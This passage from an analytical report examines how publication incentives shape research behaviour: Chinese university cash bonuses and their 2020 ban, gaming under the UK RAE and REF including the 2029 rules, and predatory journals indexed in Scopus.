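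| *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology* (JASIST, top band) | 1,737 | 2,066 | 2,488 |
| *Journal of Documentation* (second band) | 1,082 | 1,167 | 1,408 |
| *PLOS One* (third band) | 1,096 | 991 | 984 |
| *Libri* (bottom band) | 650 | 538 | 484 |

Over time, universities raised their bonuses for papers in top journals and cut them for papers in lower-ranked ones. Zhejiang University paid 525 dollars for a paper in *Libri* or JASIST in 2002 and nothing for either in 2015, while its bonus for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* rose from 6,000 to 45,000 dollars. Ordinary universities paid more than elite ones for a paper in the same journal, although elite universities' budgets were about twelve times as large. In 2016, a *PLOS One* paper earned an average of 1,661 dollars at an ordinary university and 401 dollars at a top-tier one.

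The bands made splitting a project into several papers less profitable than a flat price did. At the 2016 averages, a JASIST paper earned 3.2 times as much as one in the third-band journal *Library Hi Tech*. If a project takes 80 hours of research and each paper takes 10 hours to write, as in the earlier example, an author would need at least five third-band papers from it to earn more per hour than from one JASIST paper. But the bands, like Norway's journal levels, did not discourage splitting work between journals in the same band.

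Most universities paid only the first author. This was the rule in 118 documents, 22 of which also required the first author to be the corresponding author. Another 25 made an exception for papers in certain prestigious journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, 13 paid later authors a reduced sum for any eligible paper, and 12 had no specific rule. Because added coauthors were usually paid nothing, the bonuses gave researchers little reason to pad author lists. But they made first authorship valuable, and two colleagues could take turns as first author. They also gave Chinese scientists less reason to join projects led by someone at another institution.

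### A bonus against a salary

Quan and colleagues put the average Chinese professor's salary at about 8,600 dollars a year, and a newly hired professor's basic salary at about 3,100. Comparing these figures with the bonuses, they conclude that a JASIST paper was worth a year's salary to a new professor and that a *Nature* paper could bring up to 20 times the average professor's annual salary. But the salaries and bonuses are not directly comparable, because the salaries come from an international comparison published in 2012 that adjusted them for local prices, while the bonuses were converted at the market rate of 0.15 dollars per yuan.

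Bonuses and salaries can be compared more fairly in yuan. If one price-adjusted dollar stood for 3.5 yuan, which is roughly right for those years, the average salary was about 30,000 yuan. The average bonus for a *PLOS One* paper in 2012, 991 dollars, was about 6,600 yuan, or more than two and a half months' pay. The bonus for a JASIST paper was about five and a half months' pay, and for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* about seven and a half years' pay. Comparing the dollar figures directly would make each bonus look only about half as large relative to salary. If the salary figures leave out allowances, though, the bonuses were a smaller part of a professor's real income than these estimates suggest.

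*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) reports a similar range. Chinese bonuses could reach half a year's salary or more, against about 7.5 per cent of salary in Turkey. Unlike Australia's payments, the Chinese bonuses went straight to the author, so any effect of money on how researchers publish should be easiest to see in China.

### What the documents leave open

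These documents show what a university offered, for which journals, to which author and from what date, but not whether it paid promptly and in full or whether the offer changed how anyone worked.

Quan and colleagues call the policy successful because China's international output grew exponentially, but they also say that they did not investigate whether bonuses and the number of papers were correlated. By their figures, China's research spending rose 34-fold between 1995 and 2013 and its papers in Web of Science rose 18-fold, so the extra spending could explain the growth without any bonuses.

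They also describe a professor at Heilongjiang University who published 279 papers in one journal, *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, and collected more than half of all the bonuses the university paid between 2004 and 2009. He found new crystal structures and reported them in roughly one paper a week. This is what the multitask model predicts for a researcher who can produce small results quickly. But crystallographers may well have found his structures useful, and his colleagues, who were offered the same bonus rates, together earned less in bonuses than he did.

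The documents would be more useful combined with publication records. Australia and Norway each introduced their formula everywhere at once, but Chinese universities started, raised and stopped their payments in different years. Zhejiang paid 600 dollars for a *PLOS One* paper under its 2010 rules and nothing under its 2015 rules. If its researchers then published less in that journal than researchers at similar universities that were still paying, the bonus probably made a difference. Quan and colleagues left such comparisons to later research.

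### Submissions to *Science*

Franzoni and colleagues compared countries' submissions to a single journal, *Science*, before and after each new incentive to publish began. The journal gave them its records of 110,870 research papers submitted between 2000 and 2009, of which it accepted 7.3 per cent. They used data from 30 countries, 11 of which had introduced a new incentive in those years. Their model allows for spending on university research and for trends that affected every country.

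| New incentive | Countries | Change in submissions | Change in papers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for each paper | China, South Korea, Turkey | +46% | −2%, not statistically significant |
| Money for institutions | Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand, Norway | +24% | +21%, not statistically significant |
| Salary or promotion | Germany, Spain | +12% | +34% |

If a country sent *Science* 1,000 papers and had 73 accepted, then on these estimates cash bonuses would raise submissions to about 1,460 and leave acceptances at about 72. The acceptance rate would fall from 7.3 to 4.9 per cent, and editors would have about 460 more manuscripts to read.

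The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors?* (2011) summarised the result as more submissions with no effect on publication. The rise in submissions is fairly solid, since the estimate stayed between 28 and 46 per cent whichever factors Franzoni and colleagues allowed for. The lack of effect on publication is much less certain, because few papers from the three countries offering cash bonuses got into *Science*. The margin of error for that effect runs from a fall of 46 per cent to a rise of 78 per cent. The margin for career incentives, a rise of 11 to 63 per cent, falls within that range, so the data cannot establish that promotion works better than cash. The drop in the acceptance rate was no longer statistically significant once the model allowed for international collaboration and the nationalities of the journal's editors.

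The policies' starting dates raise further doubts about the cash result. Franzoni and colleagues date the Chinese policy to 2001, when institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences began paying bonuses, but universities had been copying Nanjing's since the 1990s. For Australia, they use the cancelled quality assessment, which they date to 2006, instead of the earlier publication formula. Turkey's policy began in 2008, which leaves two years of data. The cash result therefore probably depends mostly on China, where much else changed in those years. Franzoni and colleagues say they cannot test for causality.

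Even so, the size of the bonuses makes the rise in submissions easy to understand. In 2009 a paper in *Science* earned 26,006 dollars on average at the 40 universities, and a *PLOS One* paper 1,086. An author with a one-in-fifty chance at *Science* could expect about 520 dollars on average from submitting there. If the editors refused the paper, he lost only a little time and could still send it to *PLOS One*. Large bonuses can therefore lead authors to submit to top journals more often without doing better research.

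A reader commenting on The Scholarly Kitchen's article objected that general pressure to publish might cause both the bonuses and the submissions. That is plausible for China, where universities also required indexed papers for doctoral degrees and promotion. The study's findings also can't be extended to ordinary journals. *Science* printed about 800 papers a year throughout, so one country could publish more there only if others published fewer, whereas a journal that expands can print the extra papers that bonuses attract.

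### Who cites Chinese papers

Chinese papers also attract many citations, and China's position in world rankings depends partly on who cites them. In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) examined 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals between 2000 and 2021, and 202 million citations to them. Of the citations to Chinese articles, 57.2 per cent came from China. The domestic share was 37.1 per cent for the United States and 26.8 per cent for India. This measure is similar to the inwardness measured in Italy, except that Qiu and colleagues divide a paper with authors in several countries among those countries.

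To allow for a country's size, Qiu and colleagues subtract its share of the world's papers and call the remainder home bias:

$$\text{home bias}_c = \frac{\text{citations to } c \text{ from } c}{\text{all citations to } c} - \frac{\text{papers by } c}{\text{all papers}}$$

China's home bias was 42.3 percentage points, and its share of the world's papers was 14.9 per cent. Home bias was 23.2 points for both Iran and India and 15.9 for the United States. On this measure, the size of China's literature explains about a quarter of its home citations.

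That benchmark is probably too low. China published far more in 2021 than in 2000, so most Chinese papers appeared late in the period, when many more of their potential readers were Chinese authors than the average for the whole period implies. When Qiu and colleagues calculated the benchmark separately for each field and for four shorter periods, China's excess averaged about 30 points, although this average weights the early years as heavily as the recent ones. China's home bias was still far larger than the typical country's. It was the largest of any country in 18 of 20 fields, and allowing for distance and language hardly reduced it.

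Qiu and colleagues then reduce each country's home citations to the number predicted by its size. This keeps 14.9 of every 57.2 home citations for China. Its total falls from 16.9 million to about 9.8 million, and it drops from second place to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. In citations per paper it falls from 14th to 20th. The ranking is a good reason to be cautious about raw totals, but the correction gives no value to any home citation above the predicted number.

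Some of the excess may reflect too little citation from abroad. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022), in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, report that, in the raw data for chemistry, American papers cite Chinese articles half as often as they cite articles from other countries. If part of that gap comes from American chemists overlooking good Chinese work, Chinese authors are penalised twice, first by missing out on foreign citations and then by having their home citations discounted by the correction.

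There is some evidence of strategic citation. In countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic. Qiu and colleagues did not test any mechanism, but they also mention research on nanotechnology by Tang, Shapira and Youtie (2015), who suggested that Chinese authors may cite colleagues, or senior figures who could later review their proposals.

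The bonuses probably did not cause the home bias. Only 15 of the 168 documents tied money to citations, and the bias was already 28.5 points for papers published in 2000. University rankings and promotion rules did take citations into account and may have contributed to its later growth. The home bias shows that China's citation counts overstate its standing abroad, but it gives little indication of how much of the difference is due to gaming.

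### The 2020 measures

In February 2020 the education and science ministries told universities to stop paying bonuses for papers. Shu, Liu and Larivière (2022), in *China's Research Evaluation Reform*, trace the timing to the pandemic. Chinese researchers had published findings on the spread of the new coronavirus in foreign journals, which is how local health workers learned of them, and the public was furious. The government had issued similar instructions in 2011 and 2018 without much effect. An education ministry official gave different reasons in *破除高等学校论文“SCI 至上” 树立正确评价导向* (2020), citing speeches by Xi Jinping and public concern about universities that treated SCI papers as their main goal.

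The ministries' joint guidelines, *关于规范高等学校SCI论文相关指标使用树立正确评价导向的若干意见* (Ministry of Education, 2020), say that paper counts, citations and impact factors are not a direct basis for judging research. Papers remain the main output of basic research, but evaluators should judge them by their content, not the journal, and should judge applied work by its practical results. According to China Daily's *China moves to change paper-reliant academic evaluation system in universities*, the guidelines order universities to cancel rewards for SCI papers and call it inappropriate to set publication requirements for departments or individuals. Inside Higher Ed reported that a lack of SCI papers should no longer stop anyone from getting a degree. The ministry added that it was not rejecting the SCI or discouraging publication.

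Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020) reported that researchers who welcomed the ban also worried that China might become less competitive in science. According to Shu and colleagues, researchers also had to publish at least a third of their papers in Chinese journals and could no longer use public money for publication fees in journals below a certain standard. They estimated that between 66 and 94 per cent of the open-access papers that Chinese institutions led in 2018 would not have met that standard. If authors complied, open-access output worldwide could fall by 14 to 20 per cent.

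The covering notice from China's Ministry of Education, *教育部 科技部印发《关于规范高等学校SCI论文相关指标使用 树立正确评价导向的若干意见》的通知* (2020), gave universities in Double First-Class, the current elite programme, until 31 July 2020 to revise their rules and report back. It told other universities to follow the guidelines in light of their own circumstances. These other universities had been paying the most for each paper, so the stricter requirements applied to the universities that had less to change.

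### Compliance and substitutes

Shu and colleagues looked for effects about two years after the ban. All 31 provincial-level governments had responded within a year, but 15 only passed on the ministries' documents. The other 16 issued their own, which repeated the ministries' statements and proposed no alternative to the SCI. The education ministry still relied on citation-based indicators to select universities for the Double First-Class programme, which gave universities a reason to keep asking for indexed papers whatever bonuses they paid. In July 2021 the State Council's General Office issued further principles, which mostly repeated the earlier ones.

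According to Shu and colleagues, some universities replaced cash bonuses with points for each SCI paper and converted the points into salary at the end of the year. This would comply with the wording of a ban on direct payments while keeping the incentive. The claim is plausible, but they cite a 2017 article by Quan and colleagues, which can't document a response to a rule made in 2020. The universities' newer salary rules would be needed to establish how common the practice became.

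Output did not fall at first. Chinese authors published 590,649 papers indexed in Web of Science in 2020, more than in any earlier year. This is weak evidence of the ban's effect, because authors had written many of those papers before February, and the pandemic changed what scientists everywhere were working on. Qiu and colleagues' data extend to 2021, when Chinese authors wrote 25.8 per cent of the articles in the 461 leading journals, up from 1.1 per cent in 2000. But few universities would have expected a ban on bonuses to reduce publication in the best journals, where promotion and prestige matter most.

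Shu and colleagues conclude that the 2020 documents look more like an attempt to calm public anger than the start of a strong reform. That was a reasonable judgement in early 2022, two years after the rules came out. In *Beyond the Binary*, Zhu and Ye (2025) write that the government has explicitly advocated moving away from "SCI Supremacy" since 2020, but they still call research evaluation reform a pressing issue.

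The old price lists differed between universities, which would allow a better test. Zhejiang had stopped paying for papers in lower-band journals by 2015, so the ban should have had little effect on its output in those journals. At a university that was still paying for such papers in 2019, the number should have fallen after 2020, once papers already in progress had appeared. If it did not, then before concluding that the bonuses never mattered, the researcher would need to check whether the university had switched to points and kept paying the bonuses as salary.

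## The United Kingdom: submission records, interviews and surveys

British panels of experts had judged papers by their content for decades before the Chinese ministries told evaluators to do so in 2020. The four national funding bodies use the panels' grades to distribute about £2 billion a year. A university's grade depends on which people and papers it submits, so it can't raise its grade just by publishing more.

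The first exercise took place in 1986. Later rounds were called the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE), which ran until 2008. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) replaced it for the 2014 and 2021 rounds. Arnold, Simmonds and colleagues (2018), in *Research Excellence Framework review evidence report*, describe the funding based on these exercises as one half of a dual system. Universities may spend it as they see fit, while project grants come from separate competitions. The grades also count towards league tables, which universities use to attract students and staff.

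### What a university could choose

Panels grade each output, usually an article or a book, from one star (nationally recognised) to four stars (world-leading). Since 2014 they have also graded case studies of impact, meaning the effects of research outside universities. Outputs counted for 65 per cent of the result in 2014 and 60 per cent in 2021, and will count for 55 per cent in 2029.

In 2008 and 2014, universities chose which of their researchers to submit, and each researcher normally needed four outputs. Suppose a department has ten researchers, five with five four-star papers each and five with four two-star papers each. If the department submits everyone, half of its outputs get four stars and its average is 3. If it submits only the first five, its average is 4. English funding after the 2014 round paid nothing for two-star work, so the department's outputs would earn the same money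 either way. Submitting only five people would reduce its funding for impact and research environment, which also rose with the number of staff submitted, but would improve its place in the league tables.

| | 2008 and 2014 | 2021 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff counted | Those the university chose | Everyone with significant responsibility for research | The same group, averaged over two academic years |
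| Outputs | Normally four per person | Average of 2.5; one to five per person | Average of 2.5; no minimum, five the expected maximum |
| Papers by someone who moved | Count for the employer on the census date | Both employers may submit them | Count for an employer at publication or shortly before |
| Smallest eligible contract | 20% of full-time hours | 20%, with written evidence of a real connection if below 30% | 20%, for at least 12 months |

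The 2014 rules on impact gave departments another reason to leave people out. A department needed two case studies if it submitted fewer than 15 full-time staff and three if it submitted 15 to 24, so adding one researcher could mean having to write another case study.

The 2014 panels assessed the work of about 50,000 academics, out of as many as 145,000 who were active in research. Universities submitted 67 per cent of eligible men and 51 per cent of eligible women. Part of that gap may come from the four-output requirement, which was harder to meet for people who had worked part-time.

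### Output and the criterion of the day

Moed (2008), in *UK Research Assessment Exercises*, followed British publications through three rounds. The 1992 assessors asked for total publication counts, and British scientists substantially increased their output beforehand. The 1996 round put quality ahead of quantity, and the number of British papers in highly cited journals gradually rose. Before the 2001 round, universities counted more staff as active in research. Moed linked this to more co-authorship, since the staff's joint output did not grow with their number.

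The sequence is better evidence than a single rise would be. More money or a larger database could explain extra papers before 1992, but neither would be expected to produce a new pattern each time the assessors changed their criterion. However, Moed matched the patterns to the criteria afterwards and had no comparison group of researchers outside the system. Co-authorship was also growing in many other countries at the time.

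A later finding resembles the last of these changes. According to *Research Excellence Framework significantly increases UK university output but not efficiency* (2023), a study led by City, University of London found that universities published more high-quality research after the REF began, but that output per active academic did not increase. If so, the extra papers came from having more active academics, whether newly hired or already employed and newly counted.

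### Papers before the deadline

Each evaluation round accepts only work published by a set deadline. Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues (2023), in *Short-term incentives of research evaluations*, analysed 3,597,272 publications by UK researchers. Those published just before a deadline received substantially fewer citations and appeared in journals with lower impact factors. Both trends reversed abruptly afterwards.

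An earlier version of the study covered 190,963 publications from 2008 to 2013 that universities had submitted to the REF. Times Higher Education's *REF cycles 'force academics to rush out poorer quality research'* (2018) gives its main results as a 35 per cent increase in publications ahead of the deadline and a 12 per cent decline in citations. If researchers normally published 100 papers with 10 citations each, they would publish 135 before the deadline with 8.8 each, or 1,188 citations in all. If 100 of those papers were cited as often as usual, the other 35 would average about 5 citations each. The fall in the average could therefore come entirely from additional minor papers, but it could also come from people rushing all their work a little.

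The submitted papers are also a poor sample for this purpose. When universities chose them in 2013, they could see which papers from 2009 had attracted citations but had to guess about papers from 2013. That alone would make the older papers better cited. The later study is much less exposed to this problem because its 3.6 million publications are far more than universities ever submitted.

Queen Mary University of London's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research, new study shows* reports that the same researchers publish more steadily in years they spend outside the UK. This comparison is useful because it removes differences in ability between researchers. Moving abroad also changes other things, such as teaching duties, but those are unlikely to follow the UK's evaluation cycle.

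It is harder to establish how much harm the deadline does. If an author sends off a finished paper in October instead of January, science loses very little. Groen-Xu is more concerned about projects that take longer than a cycle, since their authors may turn to safer topics and easier journals. She thinks a five-year cycle may matter little in fast-moving fields such as computer science. Groen-Xu, Teixeira and colleagues therefore suggest varying the length of the cycle by field.

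### Hiring before the census date

In late 2015 the government asked the economist Nicholas Stern to review the REF. His report, *Building on Success and Learning from Experience* (Stern, 2016), drew on more than 300 written responses and 40 interviews. Respondents described universities that gave fractional contracts to professors who were based abroad and played very little part in the department, and universities that recruited researchers shortly before the census date. Others complained of highly selective submissions.

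But the review had asked how institutions "gamed" the system, so the responses can provide examples of gaming but can't be used to estimate how common it is. Universities also had more reason to describe their competitors' conduct than their own.

Fractional contracts were attractive in principle because someone on a 20 per cent contract counted as a fifth of a person in the staff total, while their four outputs counted in full towards the department's grades. Suppose a department submits ten full-time researchers with 40 outputs, 10 of them four-star. If it adds two professors on 20 per cent contracts, each with four four-star papers, 18 of its 48 outputs are four-star. Its four-star share rises from 25 to 37.5 per cent for less than half of one full-time salary.

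Harris, Mate-Sanchez-Val and Ruiz Marín (2024), in *Institutional 'gaming' involving staff turnover during recent research evaluation exercises*, checked the complaints about hiring against official staff records for 2004/05 to 2019/20. They focused on professors at the 24 research-intensive universities of the Russell Group. In an average year, 2.4 per cent of these professors were new to British universities, 1.5 per cent had moved from another British university and 5.2 per cent left the sector. Harris and colleagues then estimated how the probability of each outcome changed from year to year, allowing for age, salary, subject, nationality and other characteristics.

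| Academic year | New to UK universities | Moved between universities | Left the sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004/05 | +7.2 | +0.1 | −1.9 |
| 2006/07 (last full year before the October 2007 census) | +4.8 | +0.7 | −2.3 |
| 2008/09 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2012/13 (last full year before the October 2013 census) | +3.7 | +0.7 | −2.3 |
| 2014/15 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 2018/19 | +0.8 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
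| 2019/20 (ends on the July 2020 census date) | +0.1 | +0.2 | −1.0 |

*Percentage points above or below 2008/09.*

The 2014 round fits the accusation well. Recruitment from outside the sector rose every year from 2008/09 to 2012/13 and then fell, while departures fell over the same years and then rose. Britain abolished the default retirement age in 2011, which would also have kept older professors in post, but it can't explain why departures rose after the census. The case for the 2008 round is weaker. Harris and colleagues found a cycle in that round too, but their estimate for new recruits was highest in 2004/05 and fell as the census approached, so the low figure for 2008/09 may be the end of a longer decline.

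The records also partly support the complaint about fractional contracts. Newly recruited professors had contracts for 54 per cent of full-time hours on average, compared with 93 per cent for those who stayed in post. The link between short hours and recent recruitment was stronger in 2006/07 and 2012/13, just before the two census dates. A few recruits in those periods were over 65. These figures do not show how much work any of the recruits did for the department.

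Universities are also often accused of pushing unproductive researchers onto teaching-only contracts so that they won't be counted. Harris and colleagues call the evidence for this mostly anecdotal. In the staff records, few academics changed from a research contract to a teaching-only one, and more changed in the opposite direction. Transfers therefore can't have been widespread, though a few universities may have made many. These figures also leave out lecturers whose first contract was for teaching only.

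Harris and colleagues conclude that universities hired mainly for reputation rather than funding. After the 2014 round, one additional researcher with four-star work brought an English business school about £43,000 a year, while a professor recruited from another university cost about £117,000. But professors also teach and win grants, so the comparison leaves out part of what the university was paying for.

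Manville, d'Angelo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding perceptions of the Research Excellence Framework among UK researchers*, asked researchers how the REF had affected them and their colleagues. According to Harris and colleagues, half of the respondents said the REF had greatly increased game-playing, a larger share than for any other influence listed, and the answers varied little between disciplines or career stages. The question covered the previous four years, roughly the run-up to REF 2021. Staff records for those years show no rise in hiring before the census.

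Both results can be right, because researchers may have meant kinds of game-playing that staff records don't cover, such as the choice of outputs. Beliefs also lag behind conduct, since people in a department remember a star professor hired for the last census. The survey measures what people think the system does, so the 50 per cent is not the share of universities or researchers that played games.

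### What panels can and cannot see

Expert review removes much of the incentive to inflate publication and citation counts. Since a department submits a fixed number of outputs, a researcher with six good papers gains nothing by splitting them into twelve. If two submitted outputs share material, the panel credits it only once. In 2014, however, the fixed number did reward some splitting, because an author with two substantial articles was still expected to supply four outputs. Researchers who agree to cite one another gain little if the panel reads their papers. Roberts (2026), in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, notes that the arts and humanities panel will use no citation data in 2029 and that only one social science sub-panel will. The medical and physical science panels will both use some.

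Panels have limited time to read each output. In 2014 they assessed about 190,000 outputs, and their time cost £19 million. That is less than £100 of an expert's time per output, because they also graded case studies and statements about the research environment. Stern thought it very challenging for some panels to stay consistent under this pressure.

A busy reviewer may judge an article by its journal. Kelly and Burrows (2011) found that the quality of the journals in a submission, research income per head and the scale of research together predicted 83 per cent of the variation in the RAE 2008 results for sociology. This doesn't prove that the panel took shortcuts, because good sociologists may well publish in good journals and win grants. But it gives heads of department a reason to steer staff towards those journals, however the panel reached its scores. Digital Science's *Evidence for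 Excellence* (2014) put forward a similar hypothesis, that researchers' view of what counts as achievement in their field differs from their view of what will impress reviewers.

Panels also judge only what a university sends them. About 8.4 per cent of British articles in Scopus were among the most interdisciplinary 10 per cent worldwide, but only 6.4 per cent of REF outputs were. Panels gave interdisciplinary outputs similar grades to others, so the difference arose before assessment. Stern took the figures to mean that only three quarters of the best interdisciplinary research entered the REF. They do not quite show that, because they compare two shares and do not follow particular papers, but they do suggest that authors or universities held such work back.

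The same limit applies to research that was never done. Respondents told Stern that the REF drove academics towards safe topics and short projects. He considered this a potentially serious distortion but admitted that robust evidence was hard to get.

### The Stern review's remedies

Stern also considered costs. The 2014 exercise cost an estimated £246 million, of which universities spent £212 million, partly on consultants and elaborate mock assessments. He recommended that universities submit all their research-active staff and that departments supply a set average number of outputs per person, with some people contributing several and others perhaps none. Each output would count for the university where its author worked when a journal accepted it.

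The funding bodies adopted a milder version for REF 2021. Universities had to submit everyone with significant responsibility for research, with at least one output each. When a researcher changed employer, both the old and the new employer could submit that person's papers.

| Rules | Outputs submitted | Of which four-star | Average grade | Staff counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, everyone submitted | 40 | 20 (50%) | 3.0 | 10 |
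| 2014, best five submitted | 20 | 20 (100%) | 4.0 | 5 |
| 2021 | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3.6 | 10 |
| 2029 | 25 | 25 (100%) | 4.0 | 10 |

The 2021 rules stopped the department from leaving out its weaker half, and Harris and colleagues report that most Russell Group universities went back to submitting nearly everyone. But the department could now submit four papers from each strong researcher and one from each weak one, which gives it a four-star share of 80 per cent although nobody has written anything better. Nationally, the four-star share of outputs rose from 22.9 per cent in 2014 to 36.3 per cent in 2021. Better research or more generous grading may explain some of the increase, but it can't be used to measure improvement, because the rules alone would have raised the share. As in Australia and Norway, the budget does not grow with the scores, so each four-star paper brings in less money as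 their number rises.

Harris and colleagues suggest that the new rules also ended the rush to hire before the census. The change in who could claim papers seems unlikely to explain this on its own, because a university that hired a professor in June 2020 could still submit her earlier papers. Her former employer could now submit them too, which reduced the hiring university's advantage over its rival but not the number of papers it gained. The fall in the value of four-star work is a more plausible explanation. Harris and colleagues estimate that the annual return on one more top researcher in business and management fell from about £43,000 to £24,000. The pandemic may have reduced recruitment in the last months before the census, though hiring had not been rising in the years before that either. Harris and colleagues leave the cause to further research.

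### The rules for 2029

Preparations for the next round resumed in December 2025 after a pause, and REF 2029 (2026) announced the final guidance on 11 November 2026. Universities have until November 2028 to submit. Under the output rules in REF 2029 (2025), they no longer name the staff they are submitting. The number of outputs is still 2.5 times the number of research staff, but the outputs need not come from those staff. The university must have a "substantive link" to each output, meaning it employed an author in a research role for at least 12 months and at least 20 per cent of full-time hours. The employment must cover the date of publication or fall within the two years before it, or within the five years before it for books and other long projects.

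These rules largely prevent universities from improving their submissions by hiring researchers for papers they have already published. A university can't submit work that a researcher published before joining, except for books and other long projects that appeared up to five years earlier. Staff numbers will come from national records averaged over 2025/26 and 2026/27, so a burst of hiring around one date will have less effect.

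A narrower version of the hiring move is still possible. Stern wanted to credit the university that employed the author when a journal accepted the paper, but the 2029 rules credit the one that employs the author when the paper becomes public. A university can therefore still benefit from recruiting a researcher with four accepted papers awaiting publication. The rules require the university to have enabled the research, but they require no evidence beyond the employment itself. Her former university may also be able to claim the papers, since it employed her while she wrote them.

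The other opening, shown in the last row of the table above, is that there is no minimum per person, so the invented department can take all 25 outputs from its five strongest researchers. A department that takes more than five from one person must explain why, and every department must discuss how well its outputs represent its research. Nobody will score that explanation directly, but panels will consider representativeness when they grade the department's strategy and environment.

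Universities can also adjust the staff count. Wonkhe, a higher education news site, has warned that the averaged count encourages universities to optimise their pool of submissions. If a university gives a researcher a role without significant responsibility for research, it needs 2.5 fewer outputs but also loses the funding that goes with her. This was more tempting in 2021, when she had to contribute an output of her own, than it will be in 2029, when a colleague's better paper can be submitted instead, though a department short of good papers might still do it.

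Fairness is also disputed. Coe, writing for Wonkhe, sets out the funding body's argument that credit should follow the place where people did the research, which removes a reason for rich universities to poach staff. Opponents argue that researchers should be able to take their outputs with them. A junior researcher with three excellent papers and an expiring contract is less attractive to a new employer that can't submit them. The poaching argument may also be weaker for professors, as about 60 per cent of those who moved to a Russell Group university came from another Russell Group university.

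The environment element, which now also covers strategy and people, counts for 20 per cent of the result and relies heavily on written statements. In Times Higher Education's *Fears over 'polishing' of REF statements spark audit calls*, a senior professor at a Russell Group university warned that universities might embellish these statements and that staff might polish them with AI. Simon Green of the University of Salford, who sat on a panel for the pilot of this element, expected misrepresentation to be hard to prove. Universities must support the statements with indicators, but the guidance only lists examples, so universities can choose indicators that flatter them. The REF team plans to publish its audit guidance in spring 2027.

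By then the second of the two years that determine staff numbers will be nearly over. If universities have been reclassifying staff for the REF, moves out of research roles should cluster in 2025/26 and 2026/27 and then fall. But universities under financial pressure may also be cutting research posts in those years, so a test would have to compare people who kept their jobs but changed roles with similar staff in earlier years.

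## Journal records: publication targets and low-quality journals

British panels read the papers that universities submit. In many other countries, a ministry or university requires a paper in a journal listed in Scopus or Web of Science, which an official can check without opening the paper. Such a publication target is usually a minimum. A doctoral student may need one indexed paper to graduate, for example, with no extra credit for a better journal. A minimum gives researchers a reason to look for the quickest and cheapest journal that counts, unlike Chinese bonuses, which often rose with a journal's standing.

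### How a weak journal earns valid credit

Once a ministry relies on a database, publishers can make money from having their journals in it. Macháček and Srholec (2021), in *Predatory publishing in Scopus*, which its journal later retracted, described the entry criteria of Scopus as based partly on formal requirements, partly on citation figures and partly on what journals declare about themselves. A journal can meet the last kind of criterion by describing peer review that it does not carry out.

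Many open-access journals charge authors a fee, so they earn money only from the papers they accept. This need not weaken peer review, but some publishers take the fee and do little or no reviewing. Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado, called them predatory, and until January 2017 he kept public lists of the publishers and journals he suspected. Their fees are often low. *Potential predatory and legitimate biomedical journals* puts the average at 100 US dollars, close to the 98 dollars that Shen and Björk (2015), in *‘Predatory’ open access*, found among publishers with a single journal. Predatory journals that get into Scopus can probably charge more, because indexed publications are scarcer.

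Macháček and Srholec summarise earlier research in which authors gave several reasons for publishing in these journals: pressure to publish, weak research skills, not knowing what kind of journal it was, and expecting established journals to discriminate against them. Authors who were misled about a journal's quality were not gaming the metrics, but their papers look the same in the database as papers by authors who knew it was low-quality.

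If someone complains about an indexed journal, a Scopus panel can re-examine it, and Elsevier may then stop indexing its new articles. Articles already indexed generally stay in the database, so their authors keep the credit. Authors who still need papers move to another journal. Savina and Sterligov (2020) observed in *Prevalence of Potentially Predatory Publishing in Scopus on the Country Level* that such authors moved quickly, often to newly indexed journals that might be just as dubious.

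The Czech Republic's national evaluation awarded points for a publication according to whether the journal was in Scopus, and the points fed into the funding of research organisations (Macháček and Srholec, 2017, *Predatory journals in Scopus*). Macháček and Srholec also found that, worldwide, journals on Beall's lists by 2016 had published fewer than 2,000 Scopus documents in 2004 and nearly 60,000 in 2015. Some of these journals may have been respectable in 2004, since the lists don't give the date when a journal went bad.

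### Comparing 172 countries

*Scientometrics* published Macháček and Srholec's comparison of countries in February 2021 and retracted it that September, against their wishes. *Quantitative Science Studies* published a revised version, also called *Predatory publishing in Scopus*, in 2022. The detailed figures here come from the first version, but the revised abstract gives the same number of journals, articles and countries and the same percentage for the worst-affected countries.

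Macháček and Srholec downloaded Beall's lists on 1 April 2016, looked up the names in Ulrichsweb, a directory of periodicals, and checked the matches by hand. This gave them 3,293 journals, of which 324 had articles in Scopus. Those 324 published 164,073 articles in 2015–2017, or 2.8 per cent of all articles in the database. They calculated the share of each country's Scopus articles that appeared in these journals, crediting an article to every country with at least one author on it.

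Kazakhstan had the highest share, at 17.0 per cent, followed by Indonesia (16.7), Iraq (12.9), Albania (12.1), Malaysia (11.6) and India (9.7). South Korea had by far the highest share among the advanced economies, at 6.4 per cent. China's share was only 3.7 per cent, but its total of about 44,000 articles was the largest of any country.

The average share was highest in middle-income countries:

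| World Bank income group | Share in listed journals (%) | Share without Frontiers journals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2.10 | 1.33 |
| Upper middle | 2.92 | 2.51 |
| Lower middle | 3.28 | 2.86 |
| Low | 1.63 | 0.92 |

These are averages of national percentages, so Albania counts as much as India. To allow for other differences, Macháček and Srholec fitted a model to 630 observations, each a broad field of research in one of 163 countries. It includes the size of the research system, income from oil and gas, language and location. With the Swiss publisher Frontiers left out, the part of the model that concerns income is

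$$\text{logit}(s) = \dots + 0.535\,g - 0.180\,g^2$$

where $s$ is the share of articles in listed journals and $g$ is the logarithm of GDP per head in thousands of price-adjusted dollars. The curve peaks at $g = 0.535/(2 \times 0.180) \approx 1.49$, or about 4,400 dollars a head. Macháček and Srholec describe the peak as roughly the level of India, Nigeria and Pakistan.

Macháček and Srholec suspect that governments at this level demand indexed papers before they can judge research in any other way. They may well be right, but their model contains no information about evaluation rules. They looked for such data, found it for only a handful of advanced countries, and admitted that they could only speculate. iSchools' *Cross-Country Differences in Predatory Publishing* (2022) quotes the same admission from the revised version. Other explanations would also fit the income pattern. For example,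 the poorest countries may have a low share because most of their indexed papers come from projects led by foreign colleagues, who choose the journal.

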